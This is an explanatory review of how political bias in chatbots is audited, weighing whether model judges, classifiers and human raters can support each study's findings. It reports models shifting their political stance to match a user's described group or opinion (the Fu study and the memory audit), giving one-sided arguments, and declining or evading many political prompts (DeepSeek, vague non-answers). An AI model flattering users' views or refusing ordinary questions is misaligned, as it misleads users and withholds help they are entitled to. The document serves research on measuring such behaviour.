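Chen (2025), in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, sent 300 political prompts to six language models and ran the 1,800 responses through four classifiers that other people had trained. The classifiers scored partisanship, sentiment, relevance to the prompt and objectivity. All six models scored as liberal and authoritarian.

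The partisanship classifier was a DeBERTa entailment model. It labeled each text "Supports Liberalism" or "Supports Conservatism", and then "Supports Libertarianism" or "Supports Authoritarianism". Chen first tested it on twelve paragraphs, three clearly stating each ideology. It classified them all correctly, nearly always with a score above 0.95. A perfect result on twelve texts is still compatible with an error rate of up to 22% on texts this easy.

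Chatbot answers are harder to classify because many of them support none of the four ideologies. Each pair of scores has to add up to 1, so the classifier can't give both labels a low score. If an answer only recounts the history of a treaty, a small difference between two poor matches counts as a political lean. Many of the prompts concern countries such as China and Russia, and the classifier may have matched descriptions of authoritarian governments with "Supports Authoritarianism". Checking this would require human labels for some of the 1,800 answers.

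Another weakness of Chen's overall bias score is that a quarter of its weight goes to how strong the answer's sentiment is, whether positive or negative. If an even-handed answer about a war has a sentiment of −0.8, it gets 0.20 points of "bias" from its tone alone. Chen also left out refusals, so the models' scores are based on very different numbers of answers. DeepSeek Chat responded to only 12.7% of the prompts, or about 38.

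### Tests that AI companies run on their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from a strongly worded liberal one to a strongly worded conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

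OpenAI's staff wrote reference answers that meet the company's standard of objectivity and used them to check the grader while refining its instructions. This check would expose a grader that missed obvious bias or heavily penalised good answers. But OpenAI does not report how often the grader and human readers agree, so readers cannot compare the results with the grader's error rate.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on political bias than earlier ones. The worst-case scores of the earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so a 30% cut is a few hundredths of a point, small enough for the grader's reliability to matter. Even the reference answers scored above zero, so part of every score comes from the grader's strictness. The grader was also a GPT-5 model, and Trhlik and Stenetorp found that judges' biases were stronger on their own texts.

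OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This is good evidence that the average user rarely sees a biased answer, because even if the grader missed half of the biased answers, the figure would only double. It is weak evidence about political conversations, since most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, almost 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

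Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) gives a chatbot paired requests from opposing political sides, and a grader decides whether both got equally good help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader. To check it, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 also grade a sample of 250 prompts. Claude's grades came from the probability of its next token. GPT-5's token probabilities were not available, so Anthropic used the grade GPT-5 wrote out and could not set exactly the same threshold for both graders.

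The two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. When Anthropic's staff read the disputed cases, they found that the graders applied the instructions differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but never did what the user asked, for example when it said only that the issue is complex. It also passed some pairs in which both responses were helpful but one had better arguments and evidence. Claude marked both kinds of pair as uneven.

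Claude's reading seems closer to what most people mean by even-handed, but the choice is up to whoever writes the codebook. The size of the disagreement varied with the chatbot, so the choice of grader can change the gap between two chatbots and affect the ranking. The two graders will score a model about the same if it always answers in full, but GPT-5 will rate it as fairer than Claude does if it often gives vague replies to one side. Their agreement on most of the other chatbots doesn't show which grader is right about Llama 4.

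### Judges checked against small human samples

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models change their political position to suit the user. Each model commented on 450 short news items. Some prompts also described the user's political group, some included an opinion from the user, and some did both. Three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, scored every response from −10 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), and the researchers averaged the scores. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B were also among the 13 models tested.

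The judges agreed with one another less as the measurement became harder.

| What the judges measured | Rank correlation between pairs of judges |
|---|---|
| Position when the prompt has no information about the user | At least 0.91 |
| Change in position when the prompt describes the user's group | At least 0.62 |
| Change in position when the prompt has both group and opinion | 0.38 to 0.76 |

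For the human check, three volunteers from the researchers' laboratory rated 100 responses on a seven-point scale. The average human rating and the average judge score had a Pearson correlation of 0.63, with a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.73.

The 0.63 agreement between judges and people can't be compared directly with the 0.91 agreement among judges, because they come from different conditions. The 0.63 comes from 100 responses to prompts that included both a group and an opinion, where the judges disagreed most, while the 0.91 comes from the easiest condition. The figures of 0.38 to 0.76 aren't comparable with 0.63 either, because they describe changes in position, which contain the errors of two scores, while the volunteers rated single responses. A fair comparison would need the correlation between the judges on the same 100 responses. The paper also doesn't report how closely the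 volunteers agreed with one another, so 0.63 could be close to the best that any judge could do.

The main effects are still large. The gap between a model's answers to users described as right-wing and users described as left-wing ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5, on a 20-point scale. Random errors largely average out over 450 items, and the researchers remove any constant lean in the judges by subtracting each model's score without user information.

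An error by the judges could produce a gap like this only if it changed with the user, and the judges were never shown who the user was or what the user had said. So the finding that models adapt to a description of the user seems reliable. The order of the 13 models is less certain, and Fu and colleagues advise caution about the sizes of the gaps and the rankings of the models where the judges disagreed.

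The judges also flagged four kinds of one-sidedness, but no human check supports these results. The share of responses flagged for ignoring trade-offs rose from 18% to 38% when the user stated an opinion. The flags are hard to interpret because, for nearly every model and policy area, the judges flagged more than 60% of responses for slanted framing even when the prompt contained nothing about the user. Either most neutral-looking answers are slanted or the judges' threshold for flagging was very low, and only human labels could show which is true.

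In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for their position on each of 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians from the ruling and opposition sides of 23 countries. Five of the seven prompts were multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. In the other two, the model wrote a reply to the post or a comment to go with a quotation of it. Gemma 3 27B then labelled the text as supporting the post, opposing it, neutral or unclear.

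Two people checked the judge on 35 posts, and a third decided when they disagreed. The judge was right on 31 of the 35 replies and 28 of the 35 comments. With so few texts, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 74% to 95% on replies and from 64% to 90% on comments. The annotators saw the judge's label and marked it right or wrong. People tend to accept a proposed label if it is defensible, so labelling the texts blind would probably have given lower accuracy.

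In a later check in the same study, two annotators examined 30 posts on which the prompting methods disagreed and found that three of the judge's 60 labels were wrong. That is an error rate of 5%, compared with 16% in the earlier check. One would expect a judge to do worse on disputed cases, so the difference suggests that samples this small can establish little.

The design limits the damage from these errors. Osman and colleagues count a position only if at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agree, at least two of the three methods give the same position, and none gives the opposite one. If the judge mistakes support for opposition, the post usually drops out of the count instead of being counted on the wrong side. But the rules also exclude many posts. For one model, the rule for the multiple-choice answers alone removed 27% of 2,000 cases, and all three methods agreed on only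 49% of the rest.

The largest gaps are too big for the judge's errors to explain. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna supported 4% of the posts from Russia's ruling party and 42% of those from the opposition. Differences of a few points between models could be chance, since each percentage comes from only 100 posts.

### An effect of a tenth of a point

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton researchers in the Algorithms+Elections Project, had 160 American ChatGPT users ask the same political questions in their own accounts just before the midterm elections. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans).

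With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers describe these analyses as preliminary.

A judge that can only place an answer within a point or so can still detect an average change of 0.1, as long as its errors are random. The design handles random errors well. Each judge rated all four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which ones used memory. The researchers also compared answers given under the same setting to measure how much ratings vary when nothing has changed, then subtracted that amount. An average change of 0.1 can come from a few large changes rather than a small shift in every answer. In one example, a Michigan Democrat's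 answer went from 0 with memory off to −3 with memory on, and one change like that among 30 unchanged answers would produce the whole average.

The remaining risk is that the judges' errors correlate with what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that a user is a farmer and mentions farm subsidies when the user asks about tariffs. A judge that associates farming with Republicans might rate the answer as more Republican, although the answer takes no side. More farmers are Republicans than Democrats, so the error would look like a shift towards the user's party. Both judges could make this error, since both learned the same association from similar text.

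Ruling this out would take many human ratings. If human and machine ratings typically differ by 0.8 points, which is about the spread of the ratings, auditors would need about 1,000 human-rated answers per setting to detect a judge error of 0.1 points between the two settings four times out of five. A check of 100 answers would be far too small. The finding is plausible, and the blind design makes it more credible than most effects of this size, but a small shared error could still produce it.

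The judges' other main finding was that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. This is easier to trust because a recommendation is much easier to recognise than a slant, and a person could read all 576 answers in a few days.

### People as judges

An audit can avoid the problem by having people do all the judging. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University gave 30 political questions to 24 language models and showed Americans pairs of answers without naming the models. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as biased towards Democratic views.

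Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

This study measures slant as people perceive it, so their ratings have no judge error in the usual sense. With more than 7,000 evaluations per model, sampling error is also small. Chen objects that survey respondents may answer insincerely to send a partisan message. That could inflate the Republicans' ratings, but it doesn't explain why Democrats also saw a leftward slant in models from seven of the eight companies, since Democrats sending such a message would be unlikely to say a chatbot favours their own party.

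A more serious limit is that people's perception of slant can differ from actual one-sidedness. Hall acknowledges that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that a correct answer may look slanted. Checking whether a chatbot misrepresents one side's arguments requires trained readers with a codebook, and a survey of the public can't replace them.

The Washington Post tested chatbots in June 2026 with questions derived from this study. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a summary of the test, reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and took a clearly right-leaning position once. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

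Judge error could not plausibly produce a gap that wide between two equally balanced chatbots, because the judge would have to misread most of GPT-5.5's balanced answers while reading nearly all of Gemini's correctly. The order of the companies also matches the earlier survey, although the shared questions make this weaker confirmation than new ones would. The 80% figure is less certain. It depends on whether an answer that mentions the other side's case in half a sentence counts as presenting both sides, and Anthropic's graders disagreed on the same kind of question.

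### The audits side by side

| Audit | Judge | Check reported for the judge | Is the effect larger than the judge's likely error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulborn and colleagues | Fine-tuned BART | Human labels for 264 answers, scored on the 182 that passed the threshold | Yes for the leftward lean of the most biased models; its size is uncertain |
| Chen | Ready-made DeBERTa | 12 clear-cut paragraphs | Unknown |
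| OpenAI | GPT-5 thinking | Reference answers, with no agreement figure | Unknown for the 30% improvement |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 on 250 prompts | Depends on the grader for Llama 4 |
| Fu and colleagues | Three models, averaged | Human ratings of 100 responses, correlation 0.63 | Yes for the shift towards the user's group; uncertain for the order of models |
| Osman and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Yes-or-no check of 70 texts, 84% correct | Yes for the widest gaps |
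| Algorithms+Elections Project | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 | Blind rating by models from two companies | Uncertain for the shift of 0.1 points |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | 10,007 Americans | Not needed for perceived slant | Yes, as a measure of perception |

### Why a second model cannot stand in for people

Several of these audits use more than one model as judge, and a second judge is useful mainly when it disagrees. If two judges give a text different labels, at least one of them is wrong. This sets a ceiling:

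average accuracy of two judges ≤ 1 − (share of texts on which they disagree) / 2

Two judges that disagree on 10% of texts can't average more than 95% accuracy. They may both be right or both be wrong on the other 90%, so their agreement there doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy.

In the previous section's example, the judge's mistakes raised chatbot B's reported left-leaning share from 20% to 30%. If a second judge made the same mistakes, the two would agree on every answer and report the same wrong share. A human reading 200 randomly chosen answers would come across about 28 of the mistakes.

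Judges share errors like this more often than they would if their mistakes were independent, because language models learn from overlapping collections of text and pick up many of the same associations. Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested models from both OpenAI and Meta, and on average the models responded to party names in the same way. Choosing judges from different companies protects against a judge that favours its own company's chatbot, but much less against an association that is common on the internet.

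People make shared mistakes too, as the experiments on party names and partisan annotators showed. Judges are still compared with people because an audit measures what a chatbot's answers convey to readers, which is defined partly by how careful people read them. A second model gives only another estimate of that reading, and current evidence doesn't support treating it as a good one. Hall's team found that language models did poorly at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. In Harrison's article, Hall says that AI can't yet predict users' perceptions accurately, but suggests that companies could regularly survey small groups of users and train models on their responses.
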